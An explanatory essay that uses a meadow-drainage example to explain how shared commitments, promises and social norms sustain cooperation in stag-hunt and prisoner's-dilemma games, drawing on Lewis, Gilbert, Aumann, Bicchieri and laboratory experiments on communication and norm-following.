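# How shared commitments and norms against defection sustain cooperation among people, AI agents and AI developers

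## Two games and what a commitment is

Members of a group share a commitment when each has made it and knows that the others have too. People make such commitments when the group would do best if everyone refrained from something that benefits each of them individually. Neighbours agree to share the work on a common ditch, fishing crews agree to limit their catch, and governments agree to limit their weapons. Thomas Hobbes and David Hume wrote about these situations, and since about 1950 game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose, has given scholars a common way to analyse them. Researchers now also apply game theory to AI programs that deal with one another, and to companies that develop AI and fear falling behind if they alone slow down. In all these cases, the question is when a shared commitment is enough to make everyone cooperate.

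Much depends on what a member gains by defecting while the others cooperate. Two small games that differ in a single number show why.

### The stag hunt and the prisoner's dilemma

Hume imagined two neighbours, whom we can call Anna and Ben, who own a wet meadow in common. On Saturday each can dig a drain, which is cooperating because it serves them as a pair, or stay at home, which is defecting because it serves one at the other's expense. The numbers in the table below measure how good each outcome is for the person choosing, and they are the same whether that person is Anna or Ben.

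| | The other cooperates | The other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **You cooperate** | 4 | 0 |
| **You defect** | 3 in the stag hunt, 5 in the prisoner's dilemma | 2 |

The number in the lower left depends on how much of the meadow's drain one person can dig alone. If one person can dig only half, the neighbour who stays at home gets a free day and a slightly drier field, worth 3, and the game is a stag hunt. If one person can finish the drain through ruinously hard work, the neighbour gets a dry field without working, worth 5, and the game is a prisoner's dilemma.

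The stag hunt takes its name from a story by Jean-Jacques Rousseau in which hunters can catch a deer only if all of them keep to their posts, while a passing hare tempts each to leave. Some writers call it an assurance game. It has two equilibria, which are sets of choices from which no player gains by changing only their own. If both neighbours dig, either one would fall from 4 to 3 by staying at home. If both stay at home, either one would fall from 2 to 0 by digging. (A third equilibrium, in which the players choose at random with the right odds, matters little here.) Anna and Ben both prefer the equilibrium that gives each of them 4, but each may lack confidence that the other will dig.

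Let *p* be the probability Anna assigns to Ben digging. Digging then gives her 4*p* on average, and staying at home gives her 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or 2 + *p*, so digging is better only if *p* is greater than two thirds. If she thinks Ben is equally likely to dig or stay at home, digging gives her 2 on average and staying at home gives her 2.5. Game theorists call the better choice at even odds risk-dominant, and in this stag hunt the risk-dominant choice is to defect. In *The Stag Hunt*, the philosopher Brian Skyrms (2001) gets the same result from a version in which a hare is worth 3 whatever the other hunter does. His hunters can still reach the better equilibrium, but they need some trust to do it.

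In larger groups, each member has to be more confident in every other member. If ten owners share the meadow and the drain fails unless all ten dig, each must be two-thirds sure that the other nine will all turn up. If the owners decide independently, that means being about 96 per cent sure of each one. David Lewis's *Convention* (1969) gives an extreme example, which Lewis himself would have turned down. A millionaire offers to divide his fortune among a thousand men if every one of them sends him ten dollars, but he keeps the money if even one does not.

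In the prisoner's dilemma, being confident that Ben will dig gives Anna no reason to dig herself. If Ben digs, she gets 5 by staying at home and 4 by digging. If he stays at home, she gets 2 by staying at home and 0 by digging. If she believes he will dig with probability *p*, her expected gain from defecting is 2 − *p*, which is always at least 1. Ben's position is identical, so the only equilibrium is for both to stay at home and get 2 each, although both would prefer the 4 they would get if both dug. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) points out that each player needs to know only their own payoffs, not the other's payoffs or whether the other is rational. In 1950, Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher of the RAND Corporation had two colleagues play a game of this form a hundred times in a row. The mathematician Albert Tucker later supplied the story of two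 prisoners whom a prosecutor tempts to confess.

### How expectations come to match

In the stag hunt, then, the practical problem is to make each neighbour more than two-thirds confident that the other will dig. Ben will dig if he expects Anna to dig, so Anna has to consider what Ben expects of her. That depends on what Ben thinks she expects of him, and so on.

People can all know the same thing and still be unsure whether to act on it, because they don't know whether the others know it too. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Knowledge* (2001), every student arrives at a class knowing that the instructor will be late, but each may suppose that nobody else knows. Once a student says it aloud, everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. Philosophers call this common knowledge. Suppose a third neighbour tells Anna in private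 that Ben means to dig, and tells Ben in private that Anna does. Anna has heard Ben's plan but doesn't know whether he has heard hers, and if he hasn't, he may change his mind by Saturday. If the neighbour had told them both together, Anna would not have this doubt. Nobody actually reasons through the whole series, and Lewis thought that people seldom hold expectations beyond about its fourth level. He also thought that an ordinary face-to-face agreement produces the first few levels at once.

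People can sometimes match their expectations without talking. The economist Thomas Schelling asked pairs of players to name "heads" or "tails", with a prize for both if they named the same side. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, they needed to find a signal that both would recognise as the one to follow in order to win. Schelling called this a focal point. A focal point need not be the best option, and Lewis remarked that it could even be uniquely bad, as long as people notice that it stands out and expect each other to notice.

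What worked last time stands out in the same way, and Lewis built his account of convention on that observation. Roughly, a regularity in a recurring situation is a convention if everyone follows it, expects the others to follow it, and prefers to follow it provided that the others do. Some other regularity must also have been workable, and all of this must be common knowledge. Driving on the right is the standard example. Lewis also gave one from Oberlin, Ohio, where the telephone exchange used to cut off local calls after three minutes. Residents got into the habit of letting the original caller ring back, so that they didn't both call and get a busy signal, or both wait.

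The stag hunt fits this account a little awkwardly. In Lewis's version, a rabbit is worth the same whatever the others do, so he thought that hunters who always go after rabbits separately are also following a convention, though a poor one. In the table above, someone who stays at home gets 3 if the neighbour digs and only 2 otherwise, so they would prefer the neighbour to dig. Lewis's definition excludes habits that people would like others to break, so regular digging lacks the rival convention that the definition requires. Seumas Miller, whose objection appears in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Convention* (2007), thinks that hunting stag plainly could be a convention and concludes that the requirement is a mistake.

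A norm also involves more than a convention. People keep to a convention because it suits them, given what the others do. With a norm, they think that people *ought* to conform, and they reproach or punish those who do not. Lewis argued that conventions tend to become norms, since anyone who breaks one acts against the preferences of everyone involved, including their own. The philosopher Margaret Gilbert replied that this tendency is not enough, because people could follow a Lewis convention without ever thinking it binding. The difference matters in the prisoner's dilemma. No convention of Lewis's kind can keep Anna digging, because when Ben digs, she does better by staying home. A norm against defection might keep her digging, since it gives her something to care about besides the state of the meadow. On Cristina Bicchieri's account, people prefer to follow such a norm if they expect others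 to follow it and to demand that they follow it too.

### What a commitment has to change

A commitment is a pledge that gives the person who makes it a reason or an incentive to carry it out. In *The Coevolution of Commitment and Cooperation over Human History*, the philosopher Saira Khan (2023) identifies two effects of signaling a commitment. The signaler makes the promised action more attractive to herself, relative to the alternatives, and the person who receives the signal comes to think that action more likely.

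In a stag hunt, a change in expectations can be enough to produce cooperation. Lewis saw that two people who want to meet tomorrow need only tell each other where they intend to go. Each can even reserve the right to change plans, because once they expect each other at the same place, both want to go there anyway. A promise adds a separate incentive, because breaking one's word brings discredit. If that incentive is strong enough to make Anna dig whatever Ben does, the coordination problem disappears, since Ben need only follow her.

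In the prisoner's dilemma, players are still tempted to defect when their expectations match, so a commitment has to change something else, such as the payoffs. EconPort's *Commitment Problems and Devices*, a teaching text, gives the example of the Mafia's vow of silence. A prisoner who expects to be killed for informing no longer gains by confessing. In the meadow, a much milder penalty is enough. Suppose that Anna and Ben have both committed to dig, and that anyone who then stays at home loses an amount *f*, in guilt, reputation or cash. A lone defector now gets 5 − *f*, so mutual cooperation becomes an equilibrium once *f* is more than 1. But if Ben stays at home, Anna still does better by staying at home too until *f* exceeds 2, because she gets 2 − *f* instead of the 0 she would get by digging alone. Any penalty between 1 and 2 therefore turns the prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt,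 in which Anna should dig if she thinks the chance that Ben will dig is greater than 2 − *f*. With a penalty of 1.5, she should dig if she thinks that chance is greater than one half.

The rules of play can change instead, so that the game may repeat. Suppose that after each job there is a 60 per cent chance of another, and that Anna and Ben each choose between always defecting and cooperating until the other defects, then never again. If both choose the second strategy, retaliation, each can expect a total of 10. If one always defects and the other retaliates, the defector can expect 8 and the retaliator 3. If both always defect, each can expect 5. These totals again form a stag hunt. Skyrms does this calculation with slightly different payoffs and concludes that repetition turns the problem of cooperation into a problem of trust rather than solving it.

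The players might also reason differently. *Assuring Cooperation* (2010) cites the philosopher David Gauthier, who argued that people who see where ordinary self-interest leads them in such games should adopt another conception of rationality and become what he called constrained maximizers. The paper also claims that, outside textbooks, every standard way of escaping a prisoner's dilemma puts the players in an assurance game. That claim is sweeping, and a penalty above 2 in the meadow is a theoretical counterexample, since it makes digging the better choice whatever the neighbour does. But the claim fits the two calculations above, and it is a reason not to pass over the stag hunt as the easy case.

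### Four ways to commit

So far "commitment" has covered several different acts. Anna and Ben could bind themselves in at least four ways before Saturday.

Anna might make a unilateral promise to dig on Saturday. In a stag hunt, that can be enough to get both players to dig. If Ben believes her, his best reply is to dig too, and in Khan's model of the game one player's commitment secures the better outcome for both. In a prisoner's dilemma, the same promise can leave Anna digging alone, because if Ben believes her he can stay at home and collect 5. Even in the stag hunt, Ben has some reason to doubt her. Anna gains from his digging whether or not she digs herself. If she stays at home, she gets 3 when he digs and 2 when he doesn't, so she has a motive to make the promise even if she doesn't mean to keep it.

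They might exchange parallel promises, with Ben answering, "So will I." Each then has a reason to trust the other and a promise to keep. But the two promises are separate. If Ben announces on Friday that he has changed his mind, Anna's promise still binds her, although it has lost most of its point. And in the prisoner's dilemma, each still gains 1 by defecting when the other cooperates, unless breaking a promise makes them worse off by more than that.

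A conditional commitment takes effect only if specified others commit or act likewise, as in "I'll dig if you do." This protects Anna from the worst outcome, digging alone. If Ben can rely on it, he gets 4 if he digs and 2 if he doesn't, and can't get 5 by leaving her to dig alone. Three difficulties remain. If both must decide on Saturday morning without seeing each other, Anna cannot wait to see whether Ben digs, so she has to make her commitment conditional on his commitment, not on his act. If both say only "I'll dig if you do", both can stay at home without breaking their word. And if Ben digs first, Anna can gain by letting him down. Khan works through a similar case, in which one player decides whether to entrust money to another, who has promised to share the proceeds. The second player gets 20 by keeping everything and 10 by sharing, so the promise is credible only if breaking it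 costs more than 10.

Finally, they might say "Let's drain the meadow on Saturday" and "Yes, let's." Gilbert (1993), in *Agreements, Coercion, and Obligation*, argues that people who agree in this way make a single decision that belongs to both of them, whereas the usual view is that they exchange promises. Her example is a couple, Mike and Jane, who agree that he will walk the dog at three and she will feed it at five. She says they are bound by a joint commitment, which the parties make together and none can cancel alone. On this view, if Ben drops out on Friday, he breaks his word and also tries to cancel by himself a decision that was also Anna's. The payoffs are still 4 for digging and 5 for staying at home, so Ben will stay at home unless he minds doing that wrong more than he values the extra 1, or it leads him to stop deciding by such payoffs.

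## How a shared commitment helps when each would cooperate if the others did

In the stag hunt, a shared commitment only has to make Anna and Ben each confident enough that the other will dig, and it doesn't need to change their payoffs.

### How much confidence each member needs

With the standard table, Anna's threshold is two thirds because she loses 2 if she digs alone and 1 if she misses the chance to dig together. In any stag hunt, the confidence a player needs is the loss from cooperating alone divided by the sum of the two losses, which here is 2/(2 + 1). If digging alone also hurt Anna's back, so that she lost 4 instead of 2, she would need to be 80 per cent sure that Ben would dig.

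Economists sometimes express the same threshold as a chance of defection. Rosokha, Lyu and colleagues (2023), in *Evolution of cooperation in the indefinitely repeated collective action*, use the largest chance of defection at which cooperating is still the best reply, and call it the size of cooperation's basin of attraction. For Anna it is one third.

If one absentee is enough to spoil the drain, each owner needs to be at least two-thirds sure that all the others will dig. With six owners who each dig independently with probability *q*, *q*⁵ must be at least 2/3, so *q* must be at least about 0.92.

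| Members | How reliable each of the others must be | Chance that all the others cooperate if each is 90% reliable |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 67% | 90% |
| 6 | 92% | 59% |
| 16 | 97% | 21% |
| 100 | 99.6% | 0.003% |

An owner who thinks each neighbour is 90 per cent reliable should dig if the group has four members but stay at home if it has five, even though the neighbours are equally trustworthy in both cases. The other owners can make the same calculation. Once Anna realises this, she has reason to think that 90 per cent was too high, which makes digging look even worse. A large group can therefore fail to dig the drain even if every member wants it and would gladly help.

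The calculation assumes that the owners decide independently. If something made them all dig or all stay at home, two-thirds confidence would be enough in a group of any size. A public agreement can work partly this way, because all the members respond to the same event.

*Tacit Coordination Games, Strategic Uncertainty, and Coordination Failure* (1990) is the best-known demonstration of the problem. In it, van Huyck, Battalio and Beil had groups of 14 to 16 students at Texas A&M University play a stag hunt with seven levels of effort instead of two. The students could not talk. Each student's pay rose with the lowest effort anyone in the group had chosen and fell with the student's own effort. If everyone chose 7, each earned $1.30, and if everyone chose 1, each earned $0.70. A student who chose 7 when somebody else chose 1 earned $0.10. If 7 and 1 had been the only choices, choosing 7 would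 have earned more on average only if the chance that everyone else chose 7 was above 50 per cent. In a group of 16, a student would have had to be about 95 per cent sure of each of the others.

Crawford's (1991) *An "Evolutionary" Interpretation of Van Huyck, Battalio, and Beil's Experimental Results* reports that 72 per cent of the students in the groups had dropped to the lowest effort within ten rounds. The experimenters then made effort free, and 84 per cent immediately chose the highest level, 7, so the students evidently understood the game. When effort became costly again, 84 per cent fell to the lowest level within five rounds. The experimenters also split some of these students into pairs. When the pairs stayed together, 90 per cent of the students reached the highest effort within seven rounds. When partners changed every round, effort showed no clear trend, so a small group was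 not enough by itself to produce high effort.

Crawford explains the contrast with a model in which players gradually move towards whatever has paid best. In a simplified game with two levels of effort, high effort survives among pairs who keep changing partners as long as fewer than half the players slack. If everyone plays in one large group, a single slacker makes high effort a losing choice for everyone else. Rosokha and colleagues also found less cooperation in groups of four than in pairs, in a more complicated game where players competed over how to divide the proceeds.

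### Why everyone has to know about the pledges

Suppose that each of the six owners is 80 per cent reliable without a pledge and 95 per cent reliable with one. If Anna knows that the other five have all pledged, she can estimate a 77 per cent chance that they will all dig, so she should dig too. If she has heard only four pledges, her estimate falls to 65 per cent, just below two thirds, so she should stay at home. Even if the fifth owner has also pledged, that doesn't affect Anna's decision unless she knows about it.

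Even if Ben has heard every pledge, he may still have a reason to stay at home if he knows that Anna missed one. This is the problem of common knowledge again, and it is worse in a group because any one member's doubt can spoil the result for everyone. The six owners can remove this doubt by pledging at a meeting they all attend.

An experiment with visible choices instead of pledges supports the same conclusion. In *Perfect and imperfect real-time monitoring in a minimum-effort game* (2012), Deck and Nikiforakis let players see others' choices while they could still change their own. When every player could see all the others, almost all groups reached the best equilibrium. Players arranged in a ring who could see only their immediate neighbours did no better than players who could see nobody. One would expect this from the calculations above, since a player who is sure of two neighbours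 can still lose everything because of what someone across the ring chooses.

### Aumann's objection

The example assumed that people who pledge are more reliable than people who don't. The game theorist Robert Aumann challenged that assumption in *Nash Equilibria Are Not Self-Enforcing* (1990). In his version of the stag hunt, two players get 9 each if both cooperate and 7 each if both defect. If only one cooperates, the cooperator gets 0 and the defector gets 8. A player who plans to defect still gets more if the other cooperates (8 instead of 7), so they will promise to cooperate, just as an honest player would. Charness (2000), in *Self-Serving Cheap Talk*, quotes Aumann's conclusion that an agreement to cooperate "conveys no information about what the players will do".

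In the meadow example, how much Anna learns from Ben's promise to dig depends on how likely he is to make it falsely. Suppose she starts by thinking that he is equally likely to dig or stay at home, and that he would certainly promise to dig if he meant to. If there is a 50 per cent chance that he would also promise when he meant to stay at home, hearing the promise raises her confidence that he will dig to two thirds. If he would promise either way, her confidence stays at one half. Aumann argues that a self-interested Ben would always promise.

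The economist Joseph Farrell was less sure. In a 1988 remark that Charness also quotes, he said it matters whether a player decides what to do before or after choosing the message. Farrell found Aumann's criticism compelling when the player has already decided to defect, since that player has good reason to lie. But if Anna promises to dig before deciding what to do, and expects Ben to believe her, she should expect him to dig, and then she does better by digging too.

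Farrell and Rabin (1996), in *Cheap Talk*, named two properties a message can have. A message is self-committing if, once the listener believes it, the speaker has an incentive to do what it says. It is self-signalling if the speaker wants the listener to believe it only when it is true. They describe two colleagues, Susan and Roberto, who want to have dinner together and don't much mind where. When Susan says which restaurant she is going to, her message has both properties. If Roberto believes her, she will want to go there, and she has no reason to name a restaurant she doesn't intend to visit.

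With the standard table, Anna's promise to dig is self-committing, because if Ben believes it, she does better by keeping her word. But it is not self-signalling, because she would want him to believe it even if she meant to stay at home. Aumann's objection therefore applies to the standard table. It does not apply to Skyrms's version, where a hare is worth 3 whatever the other hunter does, so a hare hunter gains nothing by deceiving anyone. However, a stag hunter in Skyrms's version needs to be 75 per cent confident that the other will hunt stag, instead of 67 per cent.

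Farrell and Rabin acknowledged the force of Aumann's argument but suspected that talk would still help a good deal in getting players to hunt stag. John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten had built a theory in which players choose the equilibrium that is best for all of them, but Charness reports that Aumann's argument persuaded Harsanyi to rely on risk dominance alone. Reasoning alone can't settle whether talk helps, because both views are consistent. Players have reason to keep their promises if they expect others to believe them, and reason to defect if they expect others not to.

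### What people did when they could talk

Cooper, DeJong and colleagues (1992), in *Communication in Coordination Games*, compared one-way messages, sent by only one player, with two-way messages, sent by both players at the same time. In their stag hunt, a defector got 800 points whatever the other player did, so nobody had a motive to lie. Clark, Kay and Sefton (1997), in *When Are Nash Equilibria Self-Enforcing?*, reran that game and added one in which a defector got 900 if the other player cooperated and 700 otherwise. Charness tested three games of this second type, using one-way messages. The table lists a player's payoffs for mutual cooperation, defecting alone, mutual defection and cooperating alone, in that order.

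| Experiment | Payoffs | Confidence needed | Both cooperated without messages | Both cooperated with messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooper and colleagues | 1000, 800, 800, 0 | 80% | 0% | 53% one-way, 90% two-way |
| Clark and colleagues | 1000, 800, 800, 0 | 80% | 2% | 70% two-way |
| Clark and colleagues | 1000, 900, 700, 0 | 88% | 5.5% | 18.5% two-way |
| Charness | 90, 80, 70, 50 | 67% | 21% | 84% one-way |
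| Charness | 90, 80, 70, 10 | 86% | 13% | 88% one-way |
| Charness | 90, 80, 70, 0 | 88% | 17% | 86% one-way |

(The figures for Cooper and colleagues cover the last 11 of 22 rounds. Charness gives the threshold for the second of the three games as five sixths, but the payoffs imply six sevenths.)

In Cooper and colleagues' game, two-way messages led to cooperation much more often than one-way messages. This is probably because a one-way message reassures the listener but leaves the speaker unsure whether the listener believed it. When both players promise to cooperate, each has some reassurance about the other.

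Clark and colleagues produced the best evidence for Aumann's argument. They recruited 160 volunteers at the University of Manchester, who played ten rounds with a different opponent each time. In one game, a defector got 800 whatever the other player did. In the other, a defector gained if the other player cooperated, and so had a motive to lie. The volunteers promised to cooperate about equally often in both games, but when both players had promised, both cooperated in 93 per cent of cases in the first game and only 25 per cent in the second. Even in the second game, messages made people somewhat more willing to cooperate, so they had more effect than Aumann's argument implies.

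The results from Barcelona were very different. Charness recruited 252 people, mostly undergraduates, and in the main version of the experiment one player in each pair marked an intended choice on a paper form. The other player read it, and then both chose. One of the three games, which pays 90, 80, 70 and 50, is the standard table in other units (subtract 50 and divide by 10), so it shows directly what a promise might do for Anna and Ben. In that game, people cooperated 40 per cent of the time without messages, well short of the two thirds that would have made cooperating worthwhile, and 90 per cent of the time with them. Across the three games, 95 per cent of senders promised to cooperate and 94 per cent of those kept their word. A general habit of keeping written promises doesn't explain this, since only about one sender in ten kept theirs in a prisoner's dilemma run as a check.

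Charness also tested Farrell's remark about timing by making senders choose first and write the message afterwards. Both players then cooperated in only 38 per cent of cases, compared with 88 per cent when the message came first in the same game. The 38 per cent is an average over six separate groups of players, of which two cooperated almost all the time, two soon almost stopped cooperating, and two were still mixed after ten rounds. The order should not matter to a player who thinks only about payoffs, because nobody sees the choice before receiving the message. It may matter in practice because receivers more readily suspect a sender who has already chosen of saying whatever is in the sender's interest.

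The payoffs don't explain why promises worked in Barcelona and mostly failed in Manchester, because when Charness ran the Manchester game with one-way written messages, both players cooperated 84 per cent of the time. The remaining differences include the paper forms, the one-way messages and the participants, and the experiments can't separate their effects. But in each place the players' expectations proved correct. In Barcelona, a partner who had promised to cooperate did so more than nine times in ten, above the threshold in every game, so players did better by believing the promise. In Manchester, when the threshold was 88 per cent, each player cooperated about half the time after both had promised, so ignoring the promise was the better choice. Aumann was right that a promise of this kind need not be informative, but it can be very informative if people expect it to be.

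Truthful messages don't guarantee the better equilibrium either. Clark and colleagues ran another game in which a player who defected did better if the other defected too, so nobody had a reason to lie. Mutual cooperation paid 1,000 and mutual defection 900. Only about half the messages promised cooperation, and the players mostly used them to coordinate on defection, the safer choice.

### Stronger promises and larger groups

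If false promises are the problem, making people less comfortable with lying should help. In the standard table, a defector gains only 1 by deceiving the other player, so anyone who would give up more than 1 to avoid lying will not make a false promise. In *Coordination with Communication under Oath* (2018), Jacquemet, Luchini and colleagues asked players, before they entered the laboratory, to sign a solemn oath to tell the truth. Signing was voluntary and did not affect their pay. They then played a related game in which a receiver could take a safe 9.75 or rely on a sender. Relying paid 10 if the sender cooperated and 3 if not, so the receiver needed to be more than 96 per cent sure that the sender would cooperate. As in the standard table, the sender's promise was self-committing but not self-signalling.

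Pairs under oath reached the best outcome nearly 50 per cent more often than pairs who could only send messages. Senders told the truth more often and receivers trusted them more. About a fifth of the outcomes were still inefficient. Receivers under oath behaved much like people who played the same game against a computer program that left them no uncertainty. Jacquemet and colleagues therefore attribute the remaining failures to poor decisions rather than distrust.

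Charness cites a 1999 experiment by Weber and colleagues with a many-player stag hunt, in which coordination improved as a larger fraction of the group spoke at the same time. A message from one leader does less. Dong, Montero and Possajennikov (2018), in *Communication, leadership and coordination failure*, found that a leader who suggested an effort level or set an example by going first could raise effort to some extent in new groups. In groups with a history of low effort, neither kind of leader was enough, because some members would not follow. Members of a group that has already failed have good reason to expect that at least one of them will be doubtful, and one is enough to spoil the result.

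The members can also bind themselves a little at a time. In *A Road to Efficiency through Communication and Commitment*, Avoyan and Ramos (2023) let players in a game like the Texas one announce their intentions and gradually become committed to them. In theory, this leaves the best outcome as the only equilibrium. In the laboratory, players earned more and came closer to that outcome than with several kinds of non-binding communication.

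## How a norm makes defection less attractive

In the prisoner's dilemma, Anna gains 1 by staying at home even if she is certain Ben will dig. She needs a reason to give up that gain, and she may have one if people around her think neighbours ought to do their share.

The philosopher Edna Ullmann-Margalit argued in 1977 that prisoner's dilemmas generate norms of this kind. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Norms* (2011), she held that norms backed by sanctions let people escape the dilemma. Critics of such explanations reply that a norm's usefulness doesn't show how it arose, and that many norms are harmful or inefficient. Even a useful norm has no effect unless Anna and Ben have some reason to follow it on Saturday.

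### What people need to expect

The philosopher Cristina Bicchieri finds that reason in what people expect of each other. Her *The Rules We Live By*, the opening chapter of *The Grammar of Society* (2006), defines a social norm as a rule that enough members of a population know about and would prefer to follow if they believe that enough others follow it and that enough others expect them to follow it. Bicchieri calls the first belief an empirical expectation and the second a normative expectation. Some people also need to believe that the others might punish or reward them. The definition applies only where people's interests partly conflict but everyone could gain by cooperating, as in the prisoner's dilemma.

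Because the preference is conditional, a norm can exist even if nobody is following it. Bicchieri cites Colin Turnbull's account of the Ik, starving hunter-gatherers who mended their roofs at night so that nobody could offer to help. They knew that they would have to repay the favour.

A norm follower also differs from someone who is kind. Suppose an experimenter tells Anna that Ben will have to do the opposite of whatever she does, so one of them must dig alone. Bicchieri expects a benevolent person to dig if the burden isn't too great, while someone who only follows a norm of cooperation would see no reason to.

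### The cost of breaking a norm

Bicchieri also proposes a utility function, a formula for how good an outcome is for a player once the norm counts. Bicchieri and Sontuoso (2020) give it in *Game-Theoretic Accounts of Social Norms*:

*Uᵢ*(*s*) = *πᵢ*(*s*) − *kᵢ* · max max { *πₘ*(*Nⱼ*(*s₋ⱼ*), *s₋ⱼ*) − *πₘ*(*s*), 0 }

The first maximum runs over every *s₋ⱼ* in *L₋ⱼ*, and the second over every player *m* other than *j*. The table lists each symbol's meaning and its value when Anna stays at home while Ben digs.

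| Symbol | Meaning | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| *s* | What every player does | Anna stays at home, Ben digs |
| *i* | The player whose utility *Uᵢ* we are calculating | Anna |
| *πᵢ*(*s*) | That player's payoff before the norm counts | 5 |
| *kᵢ* | The weight that player gives to the norm, zero or more | *k* |
| *j* | The player who breaks the norm | Anna |
| *s₋ⱼ* | What everyone except *j* does | Ben digs |
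| *L₋ⱼ* | The choices by others for which the norm requires something of *j* | Ben digs |
| *Nⱼ*(*s₋ⱼ*) | What the norm then requires of *j* | To dig |
| *πₘ*(*Nⱼ*(*s₋ⱼ*), *s₋ⱼ*) | What another player *m* would have got if *j* had complied | 4, for Ben |
| *πₘ*(*s*) | What *m* actually gets | 0, for Ben |

In words, a player's utility is their ordinary payoff minus *k* times the largest loss that the norm-breaker has caused anyone else. The zero in the formula means that a breach that hurts nobody has no cost. In this example Ben loses 4, so Anna's utility is 5 − 4*k*. The full set of payoffs in the prisoner's dilemma becomes:

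| | The other cooperates | The other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **You cooperate** | 4 | −4*k* |
| **You defect** | 5 − 4*k* | 2 |

If *k* is greater than one quarter, Anna no longer gains by staying at home when Ben digs. If the same is true of Ben, mutual cooperation is an equilibrium. *Social norms and cooperation* (McCannon, 2018) reaches a similar result with a different model, in which a strong enough preference for complying with norms can sustain cooperation in a single game without communication or sanctions.

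Mutual defection is still an equilibrium. The norm requires Anna to dig only if Ben digs, so if both stay at home, neither has broken it and each gets 2. If Anna dug alone, she would get −4*k*. This is worse than in the original game because, on Bicchieri's account, a person who cares about a norm dislikes being the victim of a violation as well as committing one.

People seem to apply the norm against defection conditionally, punishing a defector less often when the other player also defected. In an experiment that Fehr and Schurtenberger review in *Normative Foundations of Human Cooperation* (2018), onlookers could pay to punish players of a prisoner's dilemma. About 46 per cent punished a player who had defected against a cooperator, 21 per cent punished when both had defected, and 4 per cent when both had cooperated. But in another study they review, people rated full cooperation as the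 most appropriate choice whatever the others did, although they were more forgiving of someone who gave little when the others also gave little.

### What a pledge can then do

When *k* is above one quarter, the dilemma becomes a stag hunt, and Anna's best choice again depends on how confident she is that Ben will dig. The confidence she needs is the loss from digging alone divided by the sum of the two losses, which is now (2 + 4*k*)/(1 + 8*k*). If *k* is 0.3, she needs to be 94 per cent sure that Ben will dig. If *k* is 0.5, she needs to be 80 per cent sure, and if *k* is 1, two-thirds sure, as in the standard stag hunt.

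However much she cares about the norm, the figure stays above one half, because caring more also makes it worse to be let down. If breaking the norm hurt only the person who broke it, a weight of one half would produce exactly the standard stag hunt, and any weight above three quarters would make digging the better choice at even odds.

Anna also has to guess how much Ben cares. Bicchieri treats this as a game in which each player is unsure whether the other is a norm follower or someone who still sees an ordinary prisoner's dilemma. (In her own example she says that a norm follower should cooperate if the chance of meeting another is above one half, but the payoffs she gives imply five sevenths.)

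A shared commitment can make people confident enough in each other to cooperate. Suppose *k* is 1 for both neighbours. If Anna thinks there is a 60 per cent chance that Ben will dig, she stays at home. If they both pledge to dig and her estimate rises to 80 per cent, she digs, although the pledge hasn't changed what she cares about. She also now knows that Ben expects her to dig.

Caring about the norm can answer Aumann's objection that a defector would make the same promise as anyone else. If Anna's *k* is above three quarters, letting Ben down is worth less to her than the 2 she gets when both stay at home. So if she meant to stay at home, she would want him to do the same and would have no motive to deceive him. But a neighbour who cares little about the norm would still gain by making a false promise, and Ben can't observe Anna's *k*, so how much her promise reassures him depends on how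 much he already thinks she cares about the norm.

### Disliking to break one's word

Anna might feel no general duty to help with drains but still hate to break a promise. The simplest way to represent this is to subtract a fixed amount from her payoff whenever she promises to dig but stays at home. This amount works like the earlier penalty *f*, so if it is above 2, she digs whatever Ben does.

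Miettinen's *Promises and Conventions* models informal agreements in more detail. A player feels guilt for breaking an agreement that the other keeps, but not if both break it or if they never agreed. The guilt may grow with the harm to the other player and with how good the agreement was for the player who broke it. In one version, guilt is the player's sensitivity to guilt multiplied by the harm and by what the agreement would have added to the guilty player's payoff. In the meadow example, Ben loses 4 if Anna lets him down, and the agreement is worth 2 more to her than mutual defection, so she keeps her word if her sensitivity is at least one eighth.

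In a special case of Miettinen's model, the amount of guilt is fixed, but it still disappears when both players break their word, so mutual defection remains an equilibrium however large the amount is. Miettinen contrasts this with a model by Ellingsen and Johannesson in which breaking a promise makes a player worse off by the same amount whatever the other player does.

A constant dislike of breaking promises and Bicchieri's norm lead to different behaviour in several situations. If nobody has promised anything, only the norm gives Anna a reason to dig. If both have promised but she is sure that Ben will stay at home, a constant penalty of 2.5 for breaking her promise would still make her dig, but a norm follower would stay at home, as would anyone in Miettinen's model. The two also differ when the harm to Ben changes. Suppose Anna's *k* is 0.2, so that she would let Ben down in the standard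 dilemma. If digging alone would also hurt his back and leave him with −2 instead of 0, her penalty would rise from 0.8 to 1.2 and she would dig. A constant penalty would stay the same. Miettinen cites a 2005 experiment by Uri Gneezy in which people weighed what they gained from a lie against the harm it caused.

The two also differ when people can break an agreement by a little or a lot. In Miettinen's example, Ray and Cal have ten dollars each, and every dollar that either puts into a common pot returns 75 cents to each of them. Suppose they agree to put in everything. Ray gains 25 cents by keeping back one dollar and $2.50 by keeping back all ten. If breaking his word is as bad for him as losing a dollar, however much he keeps back, he won't do it to keep one dollar but will do it to keep ten. With Bicchieri's function, the penalty grows with Cal's loss, so Ray keeps back nothing if *k*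 is above one third.

Many people also seem to dislike breaking a rule as such, even when it harms nobody. Gächter, Molleman and Nosenzo (2025), in *Why people follow rules*, had people move a circle across a screen while their earnings shrank, and told them that the rule was to wait at a red light. Breaking the rule affected nobody else and carried no punishment. Between 55 and 70 per cent of participants still followed it, though doing so cost them about half their possible earnings. Bicchieri's formula would subtract nothing from the payoff for jumping the light, but the experiment doesn't contradict her theory, which covers only situations where interests conflict.

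### How a norm unravels

If people follow a norm only when they expect others to, a few violations can lead to many more. Suppose ten owners share a ditch that needs clearing every month, and one of them stops coming for good. Of the other nine, the most demanding comes only if nine others came last time, the next needs eight, and so on down to an owner who needs just one. The most demanding owner stays away the next month, another owner stops coming each month after that, and by the ninth month nobody comes, although eight of the nine would have kept coming if only the first owner had stopped.

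Cooperation can decline without anyone breaking the norm outright. Fehr and Schurtenberger attribute its usual decline in repeated experiments to people who cooperate slightly less than they expect others to. If everyone does this, everyone's expectations prove too high, so people lower them, do slightly less than the new level, and are disappointed again.

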